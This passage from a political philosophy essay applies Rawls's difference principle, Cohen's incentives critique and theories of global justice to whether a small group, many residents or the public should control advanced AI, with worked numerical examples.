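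A society can use an index to rank all three arrangements. The income score is the yearly payment divided by $60,000. The power score runs from 0 to 1 and measures the power and standing open to the worst off, leaving out the vote and the other liberties that the first principle already protects. Suppose the power score is 0.1 under sole control, because the worst off have no say over the systems they depend on; 0.6 under shared control, because they can serve on oversight boards and demand explanations; and 0.7 under open release, because they can also join a cooperative that runs its own models. If *w* is the weight of power and standing, the index is (1 − *w*) × income score + *w* × power score.

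| | Sole control | Shared control | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income score | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Power and standing | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Index if *w* = 0.2 | **0.82** | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Index if *w* = 0.5 | 0.55 | **0.63** | 0.60 |
| Index if *w* = 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.61 | **0.66** |

Sole control is best for the worst off if the weight on power and standing is below 0.4, shared control if it is between 0.4 and 0.625, and open release if it is above 0.625. At a weight of 0.4, each tenth of a point of power and standing is worth $4,000 a year. Moving from sole to shared control gives the worst off another five tenths, worth $20,000, which equals the income they lose. At a weight of 0.5, the same gain is worth $30,000, so sole control would be best for them only if the controllers paid them more than $70,000 a year.

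The ranking depends on the scores as much as on the weight. If the controllers gave residents enough real responsibility to raise sole control's score from 0.1 to 0.3, sole control would rank first at any weight up to about 0.53. Open release does well only if people on $30,000 a year can get enough computing power to use the published models. If they cannot, and its score is 0.5 instead of 0.7, it does not rank first at any weight.

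The result also depends on how income is scored. Suppose each dollar above $40,000 counts half as much as a dollar below it, because it meets less urgent needs. The income scores become 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and shared control overtakes sole control at a weight of about 0.29. Someone who uses a weight of 0.35 would choose sole control under the first scoring method and shared control under the second. A proposed weight therefore means little unless its defender also specifies the scores it multiplies.

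### What could justify a weight

Rawls thought the index problem was smaller than it looks because people in better positions often have more of every unequal good. It is therefore usually clear who is worst off, and only their position needs an exact index. AI could make this less clear. An engineer who earns $200,000 carrying out the controllers' orders has more money, but perhaps less power, than a resident who lives on the payment and chairs a housing cooperative.

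To find the weights, Rawls proposed taking the standpoint of a representative member of the least advantaged group and asking which combination of goods it would be rational to prefer. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2013), in *The Indexing Problem Part One*, notes that Rawls resorted to intuition here, and calls his treatment of the index "arbitrary in the extreme". The complaint is partly fair, since Rawls had promised to replace some moral judgments with judgments of prudence. But his proposal does at least make the weight something people can discuss. For example, they can ask whether someone living entirely on the payment would give up $20,000 a year for a real say over the AI systems that assess their benefits, teach their children and advise their doctor.

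The right weight for each good depends on how much it adds to people's ability to exercise the two moral powers and pursue their aims. Income above $40,000 may add fairly little, while going from no responsibility to some could help a lot. This favors giving responsibility a fairly high weight. But for a resident with a disabled child, the extra $20,000 might pay for the care that lets a parent take part in public life at all.

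O'Neill would leave such trade-offs to democratic legislation informed by experiment. The country could try elected oversight boards in some regions and see whether residents used them, learned from them and still wanted them after paying for them. The controllers should not choose the weight, and the country should agree on the scores before it knows which arrangement will rank higher.

### A billion dollars and a penny

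Even with an agreed index, the difference principle can look absurd. In section 26 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls himself raises the objection that it seems extraordinary for the justice of giving the better placed another billion dollars to depend on whether the worst off gain or lose a penny.

He compares this with a known problem for maximin. One option pays either 0 or *n*, and the other pays either 1/*n* or 1. If *n* is a million, the first option pays nothing or a million dollars, and the second pays a ten-thousandth of a cent or one dollar. Maximin selects the second option for every *n* because its worst result is always better, although this choice becomes irrational when *n* is large enough.

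Arrow argues that maximin would seem to require medical procedures that keep some people barely alive, with little satisfaction, even if their cost reduced everyone else to poverty.

Rawls answers that the principle is not meant for such abstract possibilities, because real institutions do not let anyone move money freely between groups. In a just society, he says, the higher incomes of the better off presumably cover the costs of training or meet organizational needs. When a skill pays very well, more people learn it, and their competition brings the pay down. Open careers and a competitive economy should therefore keep huge inequalities from lasting, whether or not firms are privately owned.

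Arrow found this hard to believe. A government can easily help the rich at the expense of the poor, for instance by cutting both the top rate of income tax and welfare payments. If the incomes of all groups did rise together, he added, the difference principle and utilitarianism would recommend the same policies, and Rawls's distinction between them would not matter. The tax example shows that rich and poor can have opposed interests, but not that a penny will ever decide the matter, because the difference principle would reject the tax cut.

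But AI could remove the conditions Rawls relied on. A surgeon's high pay attracts medical students, who later compete with the surgeon. The controllers receive their $1 billion a year because they alone decide who may use the systems, so however many people study AI, none of them can compete without the controllers' permission. If AI also does most skilled work, wider education will no longer narrow the gap between the controllers and everyone else. As long as several companies compete at the frontier, as they did in late 2026, customers can still push prices down. Norman, a philosopher at Duke University, argues that Rawlsians should take large competing firms more seriously than Rawls did, including their effects on political culture and on the state that regulates them. A single controlling group would be a more extreme case than the ones he discusses.

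Suppose the controllers propose to double their own incomes, a gain of $1 trillion, and give each of the worst off one more penny a year. A 1% tax on that gain, shared equally, would give every resident about $29, so the difference principle would reject the proposal if this tax were feasible. The principle could accept the proposal only if the government could not tax the controllers or if the tax would destroy the gain. Concentrated AI control makes it more likely that the government could not tax them, because it depends on the people it would have to tax.

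Counting power makes the penny even less likely to determine the result. At a weight of 0.4, a penny a year is worth less than a millionth of a point of power and standing. With another billion dollars each, the controllers could buy up land, clinics and newspapers, which would almost certainly reduce other residents' power by more than that.

The opposite case is harder for Rawls. Suppose a reform would raise the incomes of 200 million residents by $20,000 each but cost the worst off a penny. The principle forbids it, and most people would find that ridiculous. A government that could collect any part of the $4 trillion gain could solve the problem by giving the worst off two pennies. Again, the principle has sensible results only where taxes and transfers work.

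Rawls admits that the difference principle presupposes a theory of how institutions behave. Defenders of sole control can still apply the principle to a country without competition or effective taxes, but they cannot rely on Rawls's assurance that the resulting inequalities will be tolerable. They would have to either defend the principle directly in the penny cases, where it permits vast inequality for a tiny gain to the worst off, or restore the conditions that prevent such cases, for example by letting independent companies develop rival systems.

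### Whether people choose the principle

Experiments offer another kind of support for the difference principle, though they measure what people choose rather than what is just. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) reports five studies in which people in a group with unequal prospects chose a rule for an AI assistant. The assistant could either help the worst-off member or produce the largest total for the group. Participants who did not know their own position chose to help the worst off more often than those who knew it. Differences in attitudes to risk and in politics did not adequately explain this result. Participants who did not know their position also mentioned fairness more often in their reasons, and were more likely to keep to their choice after learning how it affected them.

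In experiments that began in the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked small groups to agree on a rule for distributing income before the members knew what they would earn. Most groups chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing a minimum, and hardly any chose the difference principle.

The two results are compatible because Weidinger and colleagues did not offer a floor as an option. A person who wants a floor may well help the worst off when the only alternative is to maximize the total.

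The controllers could satisfy an income floor more easily than the difference principle. Suppose a less generous version of sole control pays $65,000 to nine residents in ten and $35,000 to the rest. The average payment is $62,000, but the worst off receive $5,000 less than under shared control, so this version fails the difference principle on income alone. It would satisfy a rule that maximizes average income subject to a floor of $30,000. Neither set of experiments tested people's views on who should control the AI, or how much income they would give up for a say over it.

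Philosophers also disagree about what ideally rational choosers would do. Johan Gustafsson argues that the parties in the original position would not choose the difference principle. *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness* replies that his models assume that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group, which is part of the dispute.

### What each person could have had

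In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025), the Rutgers philosopher Michael Otsuka defends the difference principle without relying on anyone's choice behind a veil of ignorance. He begins by rejecting an argument from Rawls's late work. Rawls imagines a society that starts with equal incomes and gradually lowers taxes on high earners. At first everyone gains, but beyond a certain point the better off gain only at the expense of the worse off. Rawls says reciprocity requires the society to stop at that point.

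Otsuka sees no reason to start by comparing equality with the difference principle. A society could instead compare equality with the arrangement that has the highest average income while guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum, and everyone might gain from that move too. Moving from that arrangement to the difference principle would then hurt the better off. Rawls regarded this rule of maximizing average income above a guaranteed minimum as the strongest rival to his principle, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred essentially the same rule. Otsuka thinks self-interested choosers behind the veil of ignorance would prefer it as well.

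He replaces the journey with a comparison of complaints. A person has a stronger complaint against an arrangement if they are worse off than others under it and also worse off than they could have been. Someone at the bottom can ask why people who would have been better off anyway should gain more at their expense. This objection is hard to answer, and those at the top have no equally strong one.

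An example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel shows how this differs from choosing behind a veil. A family with a healthy child and a disabled child can move to the city, where the children's levels of well-being will be 20 and 10, or to a suburb, where they will be 25 and 6. The suburb has the higher total, 31 against 30. If there were only one child, with an equal chance of being healthy or disabled, the suburb would be better for that child, with an expected level of 15.5 against 15. But with two children, choosing the suburb over the city makes the disabled child worse off to benefit the healthy one, who is already better off. Otsuka concludes that the veil hides something important by treating different people's lives as possible outcomes for one person.

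This defense becomes more complicated when different people are worst off under different arrangements. Otsuka imagines a country that can specialize in information technology, which rewards mathematical skill, or in industry, which rewards manual skill. Under the difference principle, the technology economy pays mechanics $50,000 and mathematicians $75,000. Under the floor rule, the industrial economy pays mechanics $100,000 and mathematicians $40,000. The mechanics can object to the first arrangement because they could have had twice as much. The mathematicians can object to the second because they could have had $75,000, they earn $60,000 less than the mechanics, and they earn less than anyone does under the first. Otsuka thinks the mathematicians have the stronger complaint overall. He accepts that other figures could reverse the result, so he derives the difference principle from the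 more basic aim of keeping the largest complaint as small as possible.

The AI example can be one of these complicated cases. Suppose everyone receives a payment of $40,000 under shared control and $60,000 under sole control. Maya, the gifted engineer, would earn another $110,000 under shared control but could find no work under sole control. Carl, who has few marketable skills, lives on the payment either way. Maya would be $90,000 worse off under sole control, while Carl would be only $20,000 worse off under shared control, but he would then have less than anyone has under sole control. The gap between the top and the bottom also counts against sole control, where the richest receive $1 billion rather than $10 million.

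On income alone, Otsuka's method does not favor sole control as clearly as the difference principle does, though Carl's low income could still be decisive. If power counts too, Carl has a complaint against each arrangement, because sole control would give him $20,000 more and shared control would give him a say over the systems that govern his life. To decide which complaint is stronger, Otsuka would need to weigh power against income, as Rawls does.

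## Asking whether the controllers need the inequality

The difference principle allows an inequality only if the worst off would do worse without it. Defenders of sole control say the worst off would do worse if the controllers had to share their power, because the yearly payment would fall from $60,000 to $40,000. Whether the worst off need the inequality depends on why the payment would fall. If AI systems simply produce more under a single management, nobody is to blame for the loss. If the payment would fall because the controllers would stop working, they could prevent the loss by continuing to work.

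### The kidnapper's argument

In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (1991) raised this problem for incentives in general. His example was the British government's decision in 1988 to cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders of the cut argued that inequality is justified when it makes the worst off better off, and that talented people produce more at the lower rate, which helps the poor. Cohen did not dispute that the talented would work less at 60%, but he argued that this was mostly because they chose to.

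Cohen compared the argument of talented people who hold out for higher pay with a kidnapper's argument for ransom: children should be with their parents, this child will not come home unless the parents pay, so the parents should pay. A family friend could rightly say this. The kidnapper's reasoning would be just as good, but he should be ashamed to give it because he is the one keeping the child from coming home. Cohen does not think the talented people are as bad as kidnappers. He uses the case to show that a sound argument can fail as a justification when certain people give it.

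His test is whether any member of a society could justify a policy by stating the argument for it to any other member, face to face. Suppose a controller visits Carl, who lives on the payment. She tells him that policy should do the most for people like him, that she and her colleagues will stop work if the legislature gets a say over the AI, and that he should therefore support sole control. Carl can ask why they would stop when they would still earn $10 million a year under shared control. She cannot justify the inequality to him by saying it is necessary, because it is necessary only if she and her colleagues choose to stop work.

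A controller might say instead that she built the systems and deserves what they earn. Cohen's objection doesn't apply to that argument, because he objects only to people who rely on incentives alone. But Rawls rejects desert and prior ownership as grounds for such inequalities, so she is no longer using Rawls's theory to defend sole control.

Cohen accepted that some people could answer Carl. An overworked surgeon might need high pay to make up for an otherwise miserable life, and others might be unable to work as hard for less pay. Cohen doubted that the second case was common, but the philosopher Samuel Scheffler objected that incentives can bring out effort that people cannot summon at will, as when a runner needs competition to reach his fastest times. Cohen admitted that he had not ruled this out. It could well be true of AI researchers, but it would be a poor defense of sole control,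 because sole control removes their competitors.

### Strict and lax necessity

Cohen distinguishes two readings of the difference principle. On the strict reading, an inequality is necessary only if the worst off would need it whatever people chose to do. On the lax reading, an inequality is also necessary if the worst off need it only because of what talented people insist on.

Andrew Williams (2009), in *Justícia, incentius i constructivisme*, illustrates the difference with three groups of workers. Without incentives, each group receives 100 units. With incentives, the groups receive 200, 400 and 800. If the most talented cared enough about the others to work just as hard for less, the groups could receive 400, 450 and 500. When the talented demand 800, the distribution with incentives is acceptable under the lax reading because it is the best one on offer. It is unacceptable under the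 strict reading because the worst-off group could have had 400.

Cohen finds support for both readings in Rawls, who defends incentives but also says that citizens of a just society act on its principles in daily life. Rawls compares the difference principle to the attitude of family members who do not want to gain unless the rest of the family gains too. Cohen argues that such people would not bargain for every dollar their talent could bring them.

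Under the strict reading, residents may still accept the controllers' offer. Parents are usually right to pay a ransom, and Cohen would often pay the talented what they ask, as "damage limitation". Residents who saw no other way to get $60,000 could reasonably accept sole control on the same grounds. They could also reasonably reject the offer, just as strikers sometimes hold out for longer than the extra wages are worth. Either way, the controllers' refusal, which forced the choice on residents, would still be unjust.

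### What explains the missing $6.8 trillion

If each of 340 million residents receives $20,000 less a year, the total annual loss is $6.8 trillion. Several causes could contribute to it.

One possible drawback of shared control is lost economies of scale. If several organizations each trained their own models, they would duplicate computing and staff. But the legislature could instead set the rules for a single operator, which would share control without losing those economies.

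Slower decisions are a more serious drawback. If the payment grows by 10% a year under either arrangement, a country that pays $40,000 when it could have paid $60,000 is a little over four years behind. At 50% growth, it is only one year behind, and a legislature that took a year to approve each new system could cause the whole loss.

The remaining cause is refusal by controllers or investors. Controllers can refuse to work or refuse to hand over the AI. A just society may not force anyone to work as an engineer. But Rawls recognizes no basic liberty to own means of production, so the legislature may change who runs the systems, with compensation if fairness requires it. If 20,000 people outside the group are competent to take over, a walkout by 1,000 controllers should do limited damage. A refusal could cost $6.8 trillion a year only if the controllers also kept the models, computers or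 knowledge needed to run the systems. Controllers who withhold existing systems are closer to the kidnapper than to Cohen's talented people, who withhold only their own labor.

Cohen set aside returns on capital, so applying his objection to investors extends it, but one of his examples is relevant. British governments in the 1960s and 1970s justified some policies by how foreign bankers, the "gnomes of Zurich", would react. A government must take such reactions as given, because the bankers owe its citizens no explanation. If foreign investors would pull out under shared control, the loss is real on either reading. But it is fair to ask investors who live in the country and share in its institutions why they would pull out.

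The following split of the $20,000 is invented.

| Cause | Yearly cost to each resident | Would it remain if nobody held out for sole control? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated systems and staff | $2,000 | Yes |
| Slower decisions | $2,000 | Yes |
| People leaving for reasons that others should accept, such as illness or conscience | $2,000 | Yes |
| Controllers and domestic investors holding out for sole control | $14,000 | No |

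On these figures shared control could pay $54,000, which would shrink sole control's lead to $6,000. An index that gave power and standing a weight of only 0.2 would then favor shared control. If holding out explained the entire $20,000 gap, shared control could have paid $60,000 all along, and the worst off didn't need sole control to get that amount.

The controllers' pay is also unjust under the strict reading, no matter who makes the decisions about AI, because the controllers could do the same work for $10 million each and leave the rest to the residents.

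Defenders of sole control should have to show what the real split is, since their case depends on it. Reporting what the controllers say they would do is not enough. Cohen notes that some people who threaten to work less are bluffing, because they enjoy the work or the money too much to cut back. The legislature could test such threats by advertising the same posts under shared control and seeing who applied.

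### Whether anyone needs control as an incentive

Cohen objects to an argument about pay, but controllers could make the same argument about power by saying that they will build and run the AI only if they alone decide what it does. Elon Musk came close to this in January 2024, when he posted that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build products elsewhere. But he added that he wanted "not so much that I can't be overturned". So even someone with unusual bargaining power publicly demanded much less than sole control.

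OpenAI once turned down such a demand. In 2017, when its founders were negotiating a new corporate structure, Ilya Sutskever wrote to his fellow founder Musk that the proposed terms could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. The other founders did not agree to the terms. Musk left the board in 2018, and OpenAI later released ChatGPT without him.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company, and said the next month that it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him that November. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within five days. He had been willing to do the job without control, but the employees' threat to leave defeated the board, which formally had control. The employees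 may have been loyal to Altman, worried about the value of their shares or convinced that the board was wrong. Whatever their motives, a legislature with a legal right to replace the controllers could face the same threat, and would need other people able to run the systems.

Investors have shown even less need for control, since they bought Anthropic's shares knowing that they could never outvote the founders. Many may have accepted this because they trust the founders' judgment more than their own. The founders have pledged to give away most of their shares while keeping their votes, which suggests that many of them care more about control than about money. But the pledges do not show that the founders would stop work if they lost control.

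People who want control often give reasons unrelated to incentives. Google's founders said in 2004 that their special voting shares would let them pursue long-term plans without pressure from the stock market. In effect, they were claiming that they would make better decisions than shareholders. That claim may justify protecting managers from investors who want quick profits, but a public body with long terms of office could provide the same protection.

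Giving in to a demand for control is also riskier than giving in to a demand for pay. A legislature that agrees to a high salary can tax it the following year. If the legislature gives up control of the AI that finances every household, the controllers can make their next demand from a stronger position.

### The claim that a rival would otherwise lead

AI companies have often said that if they don't build advanced AI, someone worse will. Altman wrote to Musk in 2015 that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Anthropic has argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier.

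This argument does better on Cohen's test than a threat to stop work. A controller who tells Carl that a hostile government will overtake the country is describing someone else's choice, for which she can fairly deny responsibility.

Her answer is weaker if she helps to create the race. Cohen noticed that British academics who wanted higher pay would say "Academics will go abroad" when they meant that they would go themselves. A company that says AI is coming regardless may similarly leave out its own part in bringing it. Each company can truthfully add that the others would continue if it stopped. Cohen replies that a member of a large band of kidnappers could say the same, and this would not justify taking part.

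Two rivals can also each use the other's conduct to justify their own. In 1991, as Cohen observed, Soviet generals could tell the leaders of Lithuania's independence movement to give up because otherwise there would be bloodshed, and the Lithuanians could tell the generals to stay away for the same reason. Both predictions might have been true, so people had to ask which side's plans were justified to decide who should give way. If two AI developers each say they must race because the other is racing, each needs to explain why it would not accept a verifiable agreement to slow down.

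A rival gives the country a reason to move fast, but it does not justify letting 1,000 people decide alone, even if nobody can influence the rival. An elected legislature could fund the fastest program in the world and still decide what the police may do with the results. Defenders of sole control would have to show that legislative oversight slows the work enough for the rival to win. That argument again rests on the harm done by slower decisions, with much more at stake, and it supports quicker procedures before it supports sole control.

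### Rules for institutions and private choices

Rawls can answer Cohen that the difference principle governs the basic structure, not each decision people make within it. A surgeon choosing between two hospitals cannot work out how her choice will affect the worst off in 20 years, but she can support just institutions, obey their rules and otherwise pursue her own aims. Scheffler calls this arrangement a division of moral labor. According to a review for the Carnegie Council, the basic structure is responsible for realizing justice and equality under this division. In *Is the Basic Structure Basic?*, Scheffler (2006) denies that the arrangement permits unlimited selfishness.

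Cohen thinks Rawls cannot put the boundary of the basic structure in the right place. If the basic structure includes everything that deeply affects people's lives, it includes their choices about work. If it includes only laws backed by force, it leaves out customs within the family, which can affect people just as deeply.

A controller falls on the institutional side wherever one draws the line. Estlund (1998), in *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls*, defends Rawls against Cohen but holds that citizens who are "operating on the basic structure" ought to shape it to satisfy the two principles. Someone who decides which courts may use an AI system, or who bargains with the legislature over the license, is operating on that structure. A controller who demands that the legislature stay out of it cannot also say, as a surgeon can, that justice is the legislature's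 job.

### Motives that nobody can check

Williams defends Rawls by arguing that principles of justice should regulate only conduct that people can publicly check. In his example, other people could ask the talented who now demand 800 units whether they would be worse off than everyone else without the extra pay, whether they are unable to work as hard for 500, and whether doing so would be a greater burden than anyone could reasonably expect them to bear. But other people have no good way to verify the answers, so a society could not tell who was living by Cohen's strict principle and who was only pretending.

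Cohen replied that this confuses justice with rules that are convenient to apply, since a hidden injustice is still an injustice. Williams answers that Rawls was looking for principles to guide cooperation among citizens, and that such principles can be more than convenient rules even if they depend partly on what people can know.

Williams's argument may protect a controller's salary, because nobody can prove what pay she would have accepted. It does little to protect her power, because anyone can read a license, a company's voting rules or a law on police use of AI and see who has the final say. The legislature doesn't need to ask why the members of a small group want to decide alone before forbidding them to do so.

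A controller might still object that it is unfair to expect her to give up power if her colleagues keep theirs. *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives* (2019) partly supports this objection, arguing that certain duties of justice bind people only if others do their part, though some kinds of exploitation may be wrong regardless. A law that applied to all 1,000 controllers at once would remove her objection.

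### How much room people have for their own aims

Cohen accepts that everyone may pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent, even if the worst off lose something by it. Estlund argues that Cohen must then also accept that people may act out of affection for particular others, meet moral duties that outweigh helping the worst off, and pursue other morally important aims. In one of Estlund's examples, Paul happily runs a restaurant for $30,000 a year while his brother Peter keeps house and dreams of being a musician. Paul would like to be a doctor in a poor area but will do it only for $100,000, because with less he could not also support Peter's music. It would be harsh to call Paul greedy, so even decent people will sometimes need unequal pay before they do their most useful work.

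This is the best reply to Cohen, and it is why the table includes some departures as a real loss under shared control. A researcher may turn down a post to care for a parent, and a strict principle that ignored her reasons would overstate what shared control could pay. But such reasons rarely require $1 billion a year, and it is hard to think of one that requires control over how the police use AI.

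The hardest case is a controller who refuses, as a matter of conscience, to work under an elected government because she sincerely believes it would use the AI to spy on its critics. She is entitled to resign, to warn the public and to refuse to build the surveillance system. But if she also keeps the models so that nobody else can run them, she is making the decision for 340 million people, and she needs an argument that her judgment should replace theirs.

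## Deciding whether the worst off of the whole world count

So far the comparison has covered one country of 340 million people, about 4% of the world's 8.2 billion. The other 96% would share the risk of an AI catastrophe but receive none of the payments. If Rawls's principles cover them too, the worst off are people abroad who have almost nothing, rather than residents who live on $60,000 a year. The example doesn't show that sole control helps these people.

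### What the payments could do abroad

The payments to residents cost $20.4 trillion a year. The same money divided equally among 8.2 billion people would give each about $2,490 a year, or $6.80 a day. Residents would lose 96% of their payment. But the World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. An equal share would more than triple their incomes.

| Use of the $20.4 trillion | Each resident receives | People abroad receive |
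|---|---|---|
| Residents only | $60,000 | Nothing |
| $3 a day for the poorest 800 million | $57,400 | $1,095 each for the poorest 800 million |
| Residents get what shared control would pay | $40,000 | $865 each for everyone abroad |
| Equal shares worldwide | $2,490 | $2,490 each |

As the second row shows, the controllers could double the income of anyone now living on $3 a day at a cost equal to about 4% of the residents' payment.

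A worldwide difference principle would rank the three arrangements by what they do for the poorest people in the world. Suppose sole control sends nothing abroad, while open release lets schools and clinics in poor countries run the published models. Suppose also that this is worth $200 a year to each of the poorest. Open release would then do the most for the incomes of the worst off, although it pays residents the least. Its higher risk of catastrophe would still count against it, since a catastrophe would harm the poorest too.

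### Why Rawls offers assistance instead

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) rejects a worldwide difference principle. He uses the original position a second time, this time with each party representing a people, meaning a society with its own government and a shared political life. The parties do not know how large or rich their people is. They agree on eight familiar principles of international conduct, such as keeping treaties, respecting human rights and fighting only in self-defense. None of them limits how much richer one people may be than another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) explains, the parties know that their people has enough to run just institutions, and they want no more.

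The eighth principle is a duty to assist what Rawls calls burdened societies, which lack the political traditions, skills or technology they need for just or at least decent government. The duty ends once they can manage their own affairs, even if they are still fairly poor.

Rawls believes a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture. He points to Japan, which became rich with few natural resources, and Argentina, which has struggled despite having many. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who studied four famines and found that the fall in food production was too small to explain them. The governments had failed to get the available food to the people who needed it. Rawls concludes that money is often essential but cannot by itself correct political injustice, and that pressing rulers to respect human rights may do more.

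Rawls's main argument against a worldwide principle is an example in which two equally rich countries both have decent governments. One industrializes and saves more, while the other prefers a slower, pastoral life, and decades later the first is twice as rich. A principle with no stopping point would tax the first country for as long as the gap lasted. Rawls finds this unacceptable because each people chose its own path.

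But a child born in the pastoral country did not choose that path. The political philosopher Charles Beitz objects that the book treats societies as moral agents with interests of their own (Beitz, 2000). If we started from individuals instead, we would ask what the child could have had. Rawls says openly that his theory is not concerned with this. If a transfer between two just societies would help the poorer of their worst-off groups and leave both societies just, he is indifferent to whether it takes place.

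Rawls concedes that a worldwide principle is understandably appealing in a world as unjust as today's. He adds that such a principle might differ little from his own duty of assistance if it had a target and a cutoff. One candidate is the philosopher Thomas Pogge's proposal that each society pay a dividend into a fund for the world's poor.

Even on Rawls's view, a country that pays its residents $60,000 would owe help to burdened societies. The help is meant to enable those societies to manage their own affairs, so cash would be only part of it. If a poor country's ministries, schools and courts come to depend on the controllers' AI, the country cannot manage its own affairs unless it can run those systems itself or replace them. Free access to a system that someone else can switch off may raise incomes without fulfilling the duty.

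### Whether the world economy is already a basic structure

Long before *The Law of Peoples*, Beitz and Pogge argued that *A Theory of Justice* should have led Rawls to a worldwide difference principle. Rawls applies his principles to the basic structure of society because it distributes the benefits of cooperation. International rules on trade and property also distribute these benefits, so Beitz concluded that the parties in the original position should not know their nationality. Pogge called nationality "just one further deep contingency", like race or social class. People do not earn their birthplace, yet it strongly affects how well they live.

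Another philosopher, Brian Barry, replied that trade does not create a relationship of this kind. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he points out that people traded pottery and weapons in prehistoric times, but it would be odd to say that they formed a single cooperative enterprise with their trading partners. He says the same of the spice trade between East and West.

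Barry was describing trade that both sides enter freely, and his reply is much weaker if one actor controls the AI on which every country depends. Europeans could live without pepper, but a country whose hospitals, power grid and tax office all run on one supplier's systems cannot easily stop buying. Carvalho warns that AI companies could launch "the equivalent of national strikes on countries" by denying them access to critical applications. The supplier would also decide which industries each country could develop, because it would set the price and the permitted uses of something they all need.

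Such a monopoly would also break a condition of Rawls's account of trade, because he expects peoples to accept free markets on the assumption that the larger economies will not monopolize them or form a cartel. If cooperative organizations have unjustified effects on the distribution between peoples, he says that peoples must correct those effects. His example of the two countries would no longer apply to a country that was poorer because the AI supplier refused it a license, since that country did not choose a slower life.

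### Whether equal justice requires shared coercion

Other philosophers accept strong duties to relieve extreme poverty everywhere but think that only people who live under the same coercive institutions can demand equal treatment in the distribution of wealth. In *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy*, Blake (2001) starts from autonomy, people's ability to shape their own lives. A state restricts its citizens' autonomy when it forces them to obey, but nobody could plan a life without settled laws. The state must therefore justify its coercion to each citizen, including the property and contract rules that leave some with less than others. It does not coerce foreigners in this way, so it owes them no such justification.

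Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist, answers that states coerce foreigners all the time by keeping them out. People sell everything they own and risk their lives to cross borders, so this coercion shapes their prospects. *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion* (Abizadeh 2007) considers the reply that border control is different because it does not subject foreigners to a full legal system. That reply would let a state owe people less because it coerces them without the protection of law.

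Whether a worldwide controller coerces anyone depends on how it uses its position. A company that declines to sell a product is not normally coercing its customers, but one that threatens to shut down a country's hospital systems unless the parliament repeals a law is coercing that country. Terms of use could also work much like the property and contract law that matters to Blake. If every firm needs the AI, the controller's terms determine who can produce what. Blake writes about states, but he demands a justification because coercion takes away autonomy, and that loss is the same whether a ministry or a company causes it.

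In June 2026, the US banned foreigners from using two Anthropic models. This was a mild example of a country restricting people around the world who had no vote there. They could still use other companies' models, so the ban fell well short of control over their economies.

*The Problem of Global Justice* (Nagel, 2005) adds a condition beyond coercion, arguing that citizens are both subject to their laws and, in a sense, joint authors of them. The state acts in their name and expects them to uphold its rules, so they can ask why they should accept arbitrary inequalities. A would-be immigrant cannot ask this about immigration law, since nobody expects the immigrant to endorse it.

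This condition seems to favor the worst rulers. Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018) records a student and a professor asking whether the case for equality would be weaker in a monarchy than in a democracy. Abizadeh argues that a tyrant could escape the demands of justice by no longer claiming to rule in his subjects' name. Nagel tries to avoid this result for colonial rule by saying that colonial rulers also acted, in a sense, in their subjects' name, because they expected their subjects to uphold the laws and were supposed to serve their interests.

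A benign worldwide controller would fit that description well, because it would claim to act for humanity and would expect governments to enforce its rules against misuse. On Nagel's broad reading, people everywhere could then demand that it justify giving $60,000 to some of them and nothing to others. A controller that relied on threats alone might not meet his condition, but treating people worse could hardly justify owing them less.

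### Reciprocity and far-reaching effects

Andrea Sangiovanni bases equal justice on reciprocity. By paying taxes and obeying the law, citizens provide one another with security, a legal system and other basic public goods, and they owe one another a fair return for these contributions. Foreigners do not take part, so they have no claim to an equal share. *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism* (Heaney 2016) modifies this view to support egalitarian obligations across borders.

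Worldwide control of AI could make many more people contributors. They might supply data, minerals and electricity, pay fees, and obey the security rules that keep the systems safe, while the systems ran part of every country's courts and defenses. They would then be sustaining an institution that provided everyone with basic public goods, and could ask for a fair return.

Reciprocity gives the least protection to people whose contributions nobody needs. If robots mine the minerals and AI writes its own training data, a farmer in a poor country may contribute almost nothing. Abizadeh notes that theories limiting justice to those who can contribute have a similar problem with people who have severe disabilities. The controllers cannot exclude only foreigners for contributing too little, because Carl, the resident with few marketable skills, may contribute no more to the AI than the farmer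 does. Carl obeys his country's laws, but under worldwide control the farmer would also have to obey the controllers' rules.

A simpler view is that people have a claim on any institution that deeply affects their life chances. Rawls gives this as one reason for applying his principles to the basic structure, but taken alone it may be too broad. When the US central bank raises interest rates, workers in Brazil can lose their jobs, but that does not obviously entitle them to an equal share of American wealth. The case is stronger if one actor controls everyone's access to AI, because that control would affect schooling, medicine, jobs and defense all at once, and people could not escape it by dealing with someone else.

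Abizadeh argues that justice is worldwide in scope whether the basic structure is defined by cooperation, coercion or far-reaching effects. Some philosophers object that, under the cooperation definition, justice can't apply worldwide because no world institutions exist to regulate the terms of cooperation. He answers that this confuses what must exist for justice to apply with what is needed to achieve it. If institutions are needed only to achieve justice, their absence is a reason to build them. The lack of a world tax office to distribute the gains would therefore not excuse a worldwide controller from sharing them. If a fully just system were impossible, the controller would still have to use the next best means, such as direct payments or cheaper access.

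### Claiming power over everyone and paying only some

These theories disagree about whether the present world economy creates duties of equal justice across borders, but they largely agree that a worldwide controller of advanced AI could create them. Under most of the theories, those duties would arise if the controller supplied something no country could do without, enforced its rules everywhere and claimed to act for humanity. It would then owe the poor in every country more than charity.

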